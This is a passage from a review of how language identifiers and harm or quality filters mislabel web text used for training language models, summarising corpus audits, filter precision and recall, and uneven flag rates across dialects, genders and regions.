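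A language identifier's probabilities add up to one, and it is trained on texts with a single correct label, so when it labels a text English, it gives every other language a very low probability. Almost any language can then rank second. A system that routes texts by their top label would send a mixed English and Tamil post labeled English to an English filter, which might miss a threat in the Tamil half. CommonLID doesn't measure this, because its annotators were asked to label only the dominant language of a mixed line.

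### Short, messy and disguised text

Short texts contain few clues to their language. UniLID was right 79.5% of the time on lines of fewer than 30 characters, compared with 99.4% on lines of 300 or more. Web pages have many short lines that consist mainly of names and numbers. GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, an Indonesian language, and a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho. Common Crawl's announcement of its benchmark, *CommonLID* (2026), includes an English reference to a Nigerian news article that an identifier mislabelled as Dagbani, the language whose FineWeb2 corpus filled up with English.

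Informal writing also lowers scores, but by less than some results suggest. Ojo and colleagues found that GlotLID's F1 fell from 93.3 on FLORES-200 to 71.8 on tweets and 64.6 on SMOL, a collection of professional translations into lesser-used languages. Most of the drop on SMOL came from languages GlotLID doesn't support, since it scored 87.1 on those it does, although the paper attributes both drops to noisy, real-world text. GlotLID supports all the languages in the tweets, so missing languages don't explain the drop there.

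When Meister and colleagues introduced random typos into a test set by replacing 10% of its characters, fastText's accuracy dropped only from 95.3% to 94.0%. When they replaced 50%, it fell to 62.6%.

Systematic changes to the text lower accuracy more. When Tichý and Libovický put a space between every letter of 10,000 English sentences, fastText's F1 fell from almost perfect to 0.12, and OpenLID, GlotLID and CLD3 scored zero. Replacing letters with identical-looking Cyrillic or Greek ones cut OpenLID's F1 to 0.54. Internet spellings such as "n00b" did less harm, and the four identifiers' F1 scores stayed between 0.72 and 0.98. They also tested Russian written in Latin letters, as many people type it on keyboards without Cyrillic, and fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored zero.

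Spammers already use look-alike letters to get past filters. English text disguised this way, or written with spaces between its letters, might not be labeled as English and could also go undetected by an English word list. It is unclear how often this happens on real pages, because a program generated all of these test sentences.

The same tests don't cover non-standard English as people speak it, such as African American English. According to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, a 2017 study by Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor found that identifiers do worse on non-standard varieties of English and on English social media. CommonLID has one label for all English except Nigerian Pidgin, which is labelled separately and has two lines.

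### Languages with no label or little training data

Some labels attract far more text from unsupported languages than others do. Fedorova and colleagues call these "trash bin" languages, and Ligurian, from north-west Italy, was one in HPLT 3.0. OpenLID-v2 had also appeared to confuse Occitan with the related Ligurian, labelling 31% of the Occitan samples in the Universal Declaration test set as Ligurian. When the team checked, they found that four of the seven "Occitan" translations were in Francoprovençal, a language OpenLID-v2 had no label for, so both the benchmark and the identifier had mislabelled them.

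OpenLID-v3 has a label for Francoprovençal and another for text that isn't language, such as computer code. It often gave the second label to colloquial, run-on sentences from parliamentary speeches, so a pipeline that deletes everything with that label would also delete some ordinary speech.

The team considered adding a label for all other languages, using GlotLID's training data. They dropped the idea after finding that about 1,500 of the roughly 1,900 extra languages had only Bible text, which GlotLID's builders call unreliable. An identifier trained only on scripture in a language may not recognise that language in a football forum or a threat. It may also favour religious pages, as Penedo and colleagues observed with GlotLID. Most of these languages have no secular test set for measuring how much ordinary text the identifier misses.

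Language identifiers can fail to recognise even a language with millions of speakers. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a test on 200 texts, 40 of them in Somali. The 176-language version of fastText recognised three of the 40. GlotLID recognised 29 and assigned the other 11 to unrelated African languages, including Wolof and Fulfulde. LangDetect did slightly better than GlotLID, but with only 40 Somali texts the difference could easily be due to chance.

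### Disputed and wrong answers

Some of the errors in these scores are disagreements about language names. CommonLID has 11,738 lines labelled Chinese and 865 labelled Mandarin. If an identifier labelled all of them Mandarin and the scorer required an exact match, its precision for Mandarin would be 7%, even if every line was in Mandarin. The same problem affects Arabic and its varieties, and Malay and Indonesian. When annotators had given a line both a broad and a narrow label, CommonLID includes a copy under each, so an identifier that gives one label per line must get one of the copies wrong.

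Pleias found that GlotLID labelled 57.7% of the CommonLID lines correctly with exact matching and 71.3% when equivalent labels were accepted, so about a third of its apparent mistakes were differences in naming. Norwegian poses a similar difficulty because it has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. A native speaker who rechecked a Nynorsk test set for Fedorova and colleagues found that 40% of the samples were also valid Bokmål.

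About 13% of the lines in CommonLID had more than one annotator. Excluding English boilerplate, annotators disagreed on only 2.3% of these lines, mostly over which kind of Arabic a line was in. The other 87% had a single annotator, and some of those labels are wrong. Pleias dropped Lingala from its test after finding that most of the Lingala samples were in other languages.

One of the GlotLID errors that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues print seems to be a mistake in the benchmark. The annotator labelled a headline about China's suppression of Uyghur religious freedom as Uzbek, and GlotLID labelled it Uyghur. GlotLID was probably right, because the headline uses the Uyghur word for China, *Xitay*, rather than the Uzbek *Xitoy*, and its word endings are also Uyghur. Uzbek is the largest language in CommonLID, with 43,189 lines, so it would be worth checking how many of them are Uyghur.

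## Human audits of published corpora

To find out how much of a published corpus is mislabelled, someone has to read a sample of it. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2020, but their percentages are not directly comparable because they used different samples, readers and labelling schemes.

### The first audits

Caswell and colleagues based their warning about small corpora on an audit of their own crawl. They ran a 224-language identifier over about 100 billion documents, labelled each sentence separately, and kept only the sentences whose label matched the most common one in their document. Speakers of each language, or of a close relative, then judged 100 to 1,000 sentences per language. Across 17 languages, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. The share was 1% for Zhuang, a language of southern China, and 99% for Divehi, which has its own script. Cherokee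 also has its own script but reached only 16%, because people decorate English text with Cherokee letters that look like Latin ones.

The team tried three repairs. The first kept a sentence if at least 20% of its words were on a list of known words. The second required a word that is common in the language but rare elsewhere on the web. The third replaced the identifier with a larger neural network trained partly on the noisy crawl. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the right language after each repair.

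| Language | No repair | Known words | Distinctive word | Neural identifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Median of audited languages | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

Word lists worked well against garbage and unrelated languages but did not help with Bhojpuri or Swiss German, which are close relatives of Hindi and German.

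*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited corpora that, unlike that private crawl, anyone could download. Its 51 volunteers checked 205 language-specific corpora from five collections. Two, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary web text, while CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix pair sentences with their translations. For each corpus, one volunteer read about 100 random lines and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, in the paired collections, mistranslated. Boilerplate and single words counted as correct, and the team asked volunteers to be forgiving, so the results are closer to an upper bound on quality.

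In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 of them none of it was. Wrong language labels explain only part of this. Of the 87 corpora, 67 came from the paired collections, where a good sentence counts as an error if the sentence paired with it means something else. More than half of the sample was in the wrong language in only eight corpora, while in 21 more than half wasn't language.

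The errors were easy to overlook because they were concentrated in small languages. In mC4, 16.0% of lines were in the wrong language when every audited language was weighted equally, but 2.3% when languages were weighted by size. The corresponding figures for OSCAR were 6.3% and 0.5%. Neither kind of average describes a whole collection, because the team chose the smallest corpora and added languages for which it had speakers.

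Some of the confusions were hard to foresee. Much of mC4's Shona text was Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, but much of its Hawaiian text was Twi, an unrelated language from Ghana. Other corpora had the wrong language code. OSCAR used the code for Tosk Albanian for text in Alemannic, a group of German dialects. JW300, a collection of religious texts that the team examined only for its language codes, had 48 corpora labelled as sign languages, which mostly contained English or Spanish. A pipeline that routes text by language code would send the Alemannic text to an Albanian harm filter even if the language identifier had recognised it correctly.

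The volunteers also flagged pornography, which made up more than 10% of the sample in 11 of CCAligned's languages. Unlike OSCAR, mC4 had been filtered to remove pages containing listed "bad words". The share of pornographic lines was similar in the two corpora when languages were weighted equally (0.4% in mC4 and 0.5% in OSCAR), but not when they were weighted by size (0.1% and 1.6%). These figures are consistent with a word list that works in large languages and does little in small ones, but the audited languages differed between the two corpora and the weighted figures are based on a handful of lines.

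### Uyghur, website by website

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MC²*, found a cheaper way to check a whole corpus. Documents in CulturaX, a cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR, come with their web addresses, and its Uyghur part draws on only 654 websites. The team checked the language of each site by hand and gave that label to all its pages. They found that 16% of the data was in Kazakh or Arabic, which use similar scripts. In OSCAR's Uyghur corpus the share was 33%. (The paper's introduction gives "up to 34%" for CulturaX, but its own data sizes support 16%.)

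The team removed 74 megabytes of foreign text from OSCAR's Uyghur corpus and 65 megabytes from CulturaX's. The share of foreign text was half as large in CulturaX, mostly because CulturaX contained more genuine Uyghur.

The misfiled text was valuable because CulturaX had no corpus of Kazakh in Arabic script, which Kazakhs in China use. The team recovered 65 megabytes of this text from the Uyghur files. Anyone who had looked for it under its own label would have concluded that the crawl had none.

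### Corpora built with better identifiers

Later builders of language identifiers added labels for noise. GlotLID's third version has more than 2,000 labels, including 157 for scripts in which it has no real training text and others for garbled encodings, badly extracted PDFs and words with spaces between the letters. These are largely the kinds of junk that filled small corpora in 2020. The model can now give such text its own label instead of classifying it as a language such as Varhadi or Chechen.

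Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) used this identifier to build *GlotCC*, a corpus with 1,275 combinations of language and script. They also checked each line separately and discarded pages on which at least 60% of the lines disagreed with the page's label. They audited 653 randomly chosen languages, looking at 20 pages from each, or every page if there were fewer than 20. On average, 93% of the pages checked for a language were in that language, and the median was 100%.

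The auditors did not speak all 653 languages, so they checked pages for a language code in the web address or HTML, a flag, a postal address or the language's name, and searched the web for similar sentences. They left out languages they still couldn't identify, but do not report how many. If they left out one language in ten, and only half of those pages had the right label, including them would lower the average from 93% to 89%. A site's own language tag can also be wrong, or describe a menu rather than an article.

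If auditors find no errors in a sample of 20 pages, the corpus's true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This hardly matters for much of GlotCC, because half of its corpora have 14 documents or fewer, so the auditors could check every document.

### FineWeb2's word lists

Penedo and colleagues also used GlotLID for FineWeb2, and added a filter for small languages based on distinctive words. For each word *t* and language *l*, they calculated an affinity:

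affinity(*t*, *l*) = occurrences of *t* in *l* / occurrences of *t* in all languages

The team put a word on a language's list if its affinity for that language was above 0.85. A word that occurs 90 times in the Bavarian reference text and 10 times in all the others has an affinity of 0.9, so it qualifies. The formula uses raw counts, so a word that is equally common in a small language and a larger related one will not qualify if the larger language has more reference text. This leaves languages such as Nigerian Pidgin with short lists, so the team also checked web addresses.

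A document counted as contaminated if it contained none of the listed words. In random samples of 10,000 documents per language, about a third of some 1,900 languages had contamination above 10%, and the team applied the filter to those languages. Because this measure is automatic, the team asked native speakers to check it on 2,000 documents each in Gilaki (spoken in northern Iran), Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

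| | Gilaki | Bavarian | Moroccan Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents really in the language | 42 | 1,389 | 35 |
| Documents the filter kept | 147 | 1,431 | 749 |
| Kept documents really in the language | 40 | 1,358 | 31 |
| Precision before filtering | 2.1% | 69.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision after filtering | 27.2% | 94.9% | 4.1% |

The filter rarely discarded genuine text, but only the Bavarian corpus was usable after filtering. Nearly three-quarters of the Gilaki documents it kept were in another language. In Moroccan Arabic, it removed 63% of the sample, although 98% was mislabeled. The contamination score is the share of documents the filter removes, so it can badly understate the problem when text in a related language contains words from the filter's word list, and overstate it when the list is too short. The finding that a third of languages score above 10% is therefore a rough screening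 result, and three languages are too few to correct it.

### The same corpus in large and small languages

HPLT 3.0 has had two audits, with very different results. In the first, reported in *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 documents in each of 23 languages, 348 on average. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of documents in the wrong language stayed at or below 4% for 18 languages, including Hindi, Finnish and Catalan. The other five were Serbian (0–6%), Yoruba (4–11%), Croatian (6–12%), Asturian (19–31%) and Bosnian (66–75%). Documents labelled Asturian were often in Spanish, and those labelled Bosnian were mostly in Serbian.

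*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) points out that the Bosnian corpora in HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2 are much larger than the Serbian ones, which makes no sense given the number of speakers. This difference in size is enough to make the Bosnian corpora suspect, even before anyone reads a page of them.

The second audit covered Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker marked 100 random examples from each corpus, using the labels from the 2021 audit.

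| Corpus | Entries | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NLLB, paired with English | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| OLDI Seed, paired with English | 6,193 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

"Wrong" here covers wrong languages, non-language and, in the paired corpora, bad translations. Much of the text labelled Lombard in HPLT 3.0 was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. HPLT 3.0 has almost five times as many Lombard entries as Glot500, but the percentages suggest that only about 193,000 are usable, compared with 154,000 in Glot500, and that difference is well within the uncertainty of samples this small. The CulturaX sample had no language errors, but it consisted almost entirely of short, bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and public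 transport stops.

The hand-translated OLDI Seed corpus was nearly perfect, but none of its text followed the spelling conventions of Eastern Lombard, the variety the auditor speaks. A corpus can therefore be correctly labeled "Lombard" and still leave out half the language.

### Wikipedia as a reference

The bot-written entries matter beyond Lombard because corpus builders treat Wikipedia as clean reference text. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, tested that assumption with an automatic audit of every non-English edition, without native speakers. They removed characters in scripts the language does not officially use, then exact copies, then near-copies. These steps removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the discarded articles were short.

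Nearly all the articles that the filters removed were near-copies, and bots had written many of these. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias, with 6.1 million articles. Bots wrote 99% of them, according to an earlier estimate, and the filters removed about 80%. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "reference". Size was a poor guide to quality. Many of the smallest languages, 113 in all, were in the best of the study's four quality tiers, while the large Swedish and Vietnamese editions were in the third.

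Tatariya and colleagues didn't use a language identifier because those that cover enough languages were trained on Wikipedia. When they tried one just to find English, it also removed genuine text in some creoles and pidgins. The script check avoids the circularity of auditing Wikipedia with a tool trained on it, but it can't detect an English article in the Wikipedia of a language that also uses Latin letters. The 12% therefore leaves out the kind of contamination that spoiled FineWeb2's Dagbani stopwords.

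To test whether the discarded text was useful, the team trained small models on the full and filtered editions in 50 languages. Most scores on a topic classification test differed by less than five points between the two. Filtering raised the score for Cebuano by 12 points and lowered the score for Acehnese by the same amount. The Acehnese drop probably occurred because that edition had only 13,000 articles and the near-duplicate filter removed 54% of them.

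### Machine-translated text

A machine translation in the right language would count as correctly labelled in all of these audits. The 2021 audit did not estimate how common such text was. The HPLT readers marked very obvious machine translation, but only as one kind of "unnatural" text, and they disagreed about what counted as unnatural. One Czech reader put 34% of documents in this category and another put 1%.

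The best-known evidence comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). They took translated sentence pairs mined from Common Crawl and merged them into groups with the same meaning, which gave 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Of these translated sentences, not of the web as a whole, 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages. In the underlying crawls, 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French sentences were either translations or originals that had been translated.

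The evidence for machine translation is indirect. Translations of sentences that existed in eight or more languages scored about 6 points lower on an automatic quality measure than translations of sentences that existed in two, which suggests that software produced them. These sentences were more common in languages with less data. A translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average in the ten languages with the least data, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Much of this text seemed to come from shallow advice articles that were written in English, probably to earn advertising money, and then translated in bulk.

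Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages. This is plausible, but they could calculate the share of sentences with a translation for only the 54 largest of their 90 languages, and they measured translation quality only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The sentence-matching tool also favours machine output. No one has a reliable percentage for the smallest languages, and those that translation software doesn't support should have much less machine-translated text. The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots could write fluent text in many languages, so the figures are out of date and probably too low.

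### What different readers can see

| Audit | Readers | Sample per language |
|---|---|---|
| Caswell and colleagues | Speakers of the language or a close relative | 100–1,000 sentences |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Speakers and non-speakers | About 100 lines per corpus |
| Zhang and colleagues | The research team | All 654 websites |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Mostly non-speakers | Up to 20 pages |
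| Penedo and colleagues | Native speakers | 2,000 documents |
| Oepen and colleagues | Native or fluent speakers | 50–1,000 documents |
| Signoroni and Rychlý | One native speaker | 100 examples per corpus |

Non-speakers can do part of an audit. Kreutzer and colleagues had them repeat some of the speakers' work. On six OSCAR corpora, their labels matched the speakers' 98% of the time. On CCAligned, where they also had to judge translations, they agreed with the speakers on whether a line was usable 79% of the time, and only 64% for Turkish. A non-speaker can see that a "Japanese" corpus is full of Spanish, but telling Piedmontese from Lombard takes someone who knows at least one of them, and newer corpora still mislabel closely related languages like these. Speakers are scarce, and *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) tests AI agents as auditors on FineWeb2's Slovak text.

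Audit results vary even when the auditors speak the language. The 2021 audit rated 12% of WikiMatrix's English–Lombard pairs as correct, while Signoroni and Rychlý rated 25% of the same collection as usable. The corpus hadn't improved in between; different samples and readers doubled the figure. A similar difference between two corpora would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

Error rates also depend on whether an audit counts documents or sentences. A Yoruba article with an English menu is one correctly labelled document, but it contains several lines in the wrong language. In HPLT 3.0, software assigned only 71.5% of segments to the language of their document, averaged over languages, although the readers found few mislabelled documents in most of the languages they checked. Some of the other segments were surely too short to identify. The 16% of mC4 lines that were in the wrong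 language may include foreign lines on correctly labelled pages, so that figure isn't comparable with HPLT's document figures.

The biggest gap is recall. Every audit here starts with text that already has the label, so it measures precision and can't count the pages the label missed. The recall figures that do appear are narrower. FineWeb2's word lists kept 89–98% of the genuine documents that GlotLID had already found. Caswell and colleagues' neural identifier had a median recall of 98.7% on clean test sentences. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a comparable model to the noisier CCAligned corpora and required both sides of each pair to pass, median precision rose from 14% to 44% but recall fell by 77.5%.

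A few results show some of the missing text. One is the Kazakh in the Uyghur files. Another comes from Kargaran and colleagues, who ran GlotLID and an older identifier on the same crawl and examined 20 pages in minority languages on which the two disagreed. GlotLID correctly labelled ten pages that the older program left unlabelled, and missed two that the older program got right. Twenty pages are far too few to estimate recall, and the comparison leaves out pages that both programs missed. CommonLID's hand-labelled web lines allow a rough estimate of recall.

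### Which languages have improved

The largest languages had little room for improvement, since the eight biggest in mC4 were already nearly free of errors in 2021. The large languages in HPLT 3.0 are also nearly free of errors. The clearest gains are among small languages that earlier identifiers had no label for or confused with junk. Most of GlotCC's audited corpora are in the right language, even allowing for lenient checking, and Bavarian in FineWeb2 rose from 69% to 95%.

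Corpus quality has improved much less for languages with a bigger or better-documented relative. Recent corpora for Bosnian, Asturian, Lombard, Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic are seriously contaminated, even though they were built with language identifiers that do well on clean tests. No team has repeated one audit with the same readers and rules on successive corpora, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

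The cleaner small corpora are also very narrow. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from sites associated with the Bible or Wikipedia. The language labels on these documents may well be right, but a developer building or testing a harm filter for one of these languages would find few insults, rumours or threats in the data.

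## Audits of quality and toxicity filters

A correct language label sends a document to the right filters, but those filters also make errors. Researchers have audited both harm filters and quality filters, which are meant to make a model more capable, but almost all of these audits were in English.

### Why quality and harm need separate filters

A typical quality classifier learns to tell a small set of admired documents, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what its score means. If *p<sub>ref</sub>* is how common a kind of text is in the reference set and *p<sub>web</sub>* is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

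*p<sub>ref</sub>* / (*p<sub>ref</sub>* + *p<sub>web</sub>*)

Text four times as common in the reference set as on the web scores 0.8, while text equally common in both scores 0.5, however often it appears in the reference set. A document can therefore score higher by being unlike the ordinary web as well as by resembling the reference set. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on the top-scoring documents, stricter selection usually improved the models' answers to science questions but often made them worse at predicting the reference documents.

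The formula does not measure harm, so a well-written racist essay could easily outscore a harmless shopping page. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested this on Common Crawl text that mentions named people. They trained one quality classifier on Wikipedia and another on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The Wikipedia classifier removed 15% of all sentences but only 9.5% (the paper's text implies 6.5%) of those that a harm filter had flagged. The OpenWebText classifier removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. Both classifiers therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the text they kept, by about 6% and 26% in relative terms.

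Harm filters can't replace quality filters either, because they pass menus, spam and garbled text that contain nothing offensive.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) compared Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb by using GPT-4o with a detailed prompt, which they call TTP, to label a million pages from each. The prompt separates toxic pages, which promote or assist harm, from topical pages, which only discuss a harmful subject.

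| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

FineWeb had almost the same share of toxic pages as raw Common Crawl but three times the share of topical ones. A crude harm filter is therefore riskier to use on FineWeb, which had almost three topical pages for every toxic one. FineWeb also had less toxic sexual content (0.9% against 2.2%) but more toxic content about self-harm (1.6% against 0.9%), a category that includes extreme dieting.

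### How word lists and classifiers decide

C4's word-list filter removes any page that contains a listed word, so longer pages have more chances of being removed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published the corpus with and without this filter. The filter reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

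Many matches are also harmless. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, "dick" was among the five most frequent matches for this list, which they call the Shutterstock lexicon. Every sentence in the sample mentions a person, so many of these matches probably referred to men named Dick. The top five for a second list, based on the Hatebase collection of slurs, included "married to".

A fastText toxicity classifier averages the embeddings of all the words in a text, as GlotLID does to identify a language, and turns the average into a probability that the text is toxic. The Dolma corpus uses one trained on Jigsaw, a public set of comments labelled for toxicity. One mild swear word doesn't necessarily decide the result, but averaging discards most of the word order, so the classifier has trouble telling a threat from a report of one. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence that mentions blood clots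 and scraping skin to explain how doctors examine warts.

Transformer classifiers process each word together with the words around it, so they can distinguish shooting a film from shooting a person. HateBERT, for example, is the language model BERT, trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. Many of these classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time, so a developer has to split a long page and combine the scores of the pieces. Mendu and colleagues did this for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, by taking the highest score of any 500-character piece. This gives long pages more chances of a false alarm, as happens with word lists.

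Guardrails are usually larger transformers. The ones audited below have about eight billion parameters and label a text "safe" or "unsafe" by checking it against a list of forbidden categories.

### Precision and recall on labelled text

Measuring a harm filter's errors requires text labelled independently of the filter. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages, and they also used OpenAI's public moderation test of 1,680 short texts.

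| System | Precision, web pages | Recall, web pages | Precision, short texts | Recall, short texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TTP prompt with GPT-4o | 87% | 79% | 72% | 91% |
| Perspective API | 80% | 51% | 82% | 55% |
| HarmFormer | – | – | 64% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | 56% | 81% |

The team trained HarmFormer, a small transformer, on TTP's labels to filter at web scale. The paper reports 88% precision and 81% recall on web pages, but the test used TTP's labels as the correct answers, so these figures measure how well HarmFormer reproduces TTP's labels, including the mistaken ones.

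The precision figures don't carry over to a real crawl. About a third of the 491 pages were toxic, compared with perhaps one in 25 on the web, and precision falls as toxic pages get rarer. On the other hand, most of the harmless test pages were chosen because an earlier prompt had flagged them as possibly harmful, so they were harder to classify than typical web pages. That selection probably inflates measured recall, because harmful pages that the earlier prompt missed had little chance of entering the test.

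TTP found 87% of toxic pages with sexual content but only 61% of those with hate or violence, partly because it handled news reports that repeat hateful statements poorly. Recall also depended on the model that ran the prompt, falling to 23% with Gemma 2 and 3% with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The team had tuned the prompt's wording for GPT-4o, and all of these models are now old.

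In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested filters on FineWeb pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Of the pages that scored 3 or more, the profanity checker used for an older corpus, the Pile, flagged 9%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26%, and the team's pair of classifiers flagged 75%. The comparison favours the team's classifiers, because one was trained on the same kind of labels and the other used the same scoring instructions. A score of 3 also covers stereotypes and brief mentions of weapons, which Llama Guard was not necessarily built to flag. Even so, a guardrail like Llama Guard 3, with 81% recall on short moderation examples, can miss most of the web pages that another developer wants to filter out.

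### Seven systems on the same sentences

Harm filters also differ in what they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Dolma's fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and the profanity checker flagged 2,155. Only about a quarter of all the flagged sentences were flagged by both. Their benchmark has no human labels, so it can't show which filter was right, and they report no precision or recall.

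A larger audit added guardrails and human readers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) took sentences mentioning gender or regional origin from about 103,000 English Common Crawl pages. They ran four filters (the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) and three guardrails (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, from academic research). At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences, and another 257,210 from the same pages passed all four.

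The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard had only 0.34 and 0.30 with them, respectively. The Shutterstock list had kappas of 0.25 to 0.50 with the guardrails, while the other three filters agreed with the guardrails only weakly. Stranisci and colleagues take the Shutterstock result as a sign that guardrail decisions are tied to blocklisted words. Another possible explanation is that the list and the guardrails all target sexual content, which is common on the web.

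Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences that had passed all four filters (1.5% to 4.2%). Two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters is designed to detect. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's flags, 2,948 sentences, were for "representation and toxicity", which three of the filters target. Advertisements for cannabis sweets and a sexual webcam site passed all four filters. People checked only a small sample of the guardrails' decisions, so most of these cases are disagreements between systems rather than confirmed misses.

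### Flag rates for different groups

The audit's most striking results concern the people mentioned in the sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged by each system except HateBERT, which flagged almost none.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
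| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Its figures show large gaps for the three guardrails and the Shutterstock list, but not for the other three filters.

These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't show what share of all sentences about a group each filter would remove. Suppose a list flags 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and no other filter flags any, so the list's rate for that group is 100%. If the list flags 100 of 1,000 sentences about another group and other filters flag 100 more, its rate is 50%, although it removes ten times as many sentences.

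The same problem affects the highest rates in the audit. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the selected sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates this high might come from a batch of similar adult pages. Testing this would require the flag rate among all sentences that mention the region, and a comparison of sentences with similar content.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark does start from all mentions of named people. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. This sample therefore shows a gender gap, but the removal rates are far lower than the later audit's percentages might suggest. Part of the gap comes from pornography, which the list is meant to remove. Pornographic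 actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text.

### What the 88.5% figure means

Two linguistics students read 500 of the audit's sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails had flagged. The sample can't support the conclusion that nearly nine in ten filter deletions are mistakes.

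Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, which can raise the share of flagged sentences that readers would keep. In a hypothetical case, a filter flags 1,000 sentences. Guardrails agree on 900 of them, of which readers would keep half, and disagree on 100, of which readers would keep 95%. Readers would then keep 54.5% of all the flagged sentences, but 86% of a sample with 20 sentences from the first group and 80 from the second. The audit could have corrected for this by weighting each group by how common it is, but it gives no weighted figure.

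All the sentences also came from text about gender or origin, where harmless identity words are especially likely to trigger a filter. A filter's error rate on recipes or chemistry forums could be very different.

The two readers often disagreed. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but most answers were "keep", so their kappa was only 0.46. If they removed similar numbers of sentences, these figures imply that they marked about 120 of the 500 for removal between them but agreed on only about 45 of those. Some choices depended more on values than on facts, and another pair of readers might have made the opposite ones. The two marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because they made sex workers visible. One of the 22 was an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad.

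The audit shows that careful readers would keep many of the sentences these filters remove, for reasons such as the medical information or first-person testimony they contain. It doesn't show how often the filters remove such sentences across a corpus.

### Dialect, subject and region

In an early audit of harm filtering, Dodge and colleagues found that the word list used to filter C4 disproportionately removed African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later ran a dialect detector on versions of C4 made with and without the word list. The detector labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language in the version without the list and 280,604 in the version with it, so the list had removed 37% of these documents, compared with 8% of documents overall.

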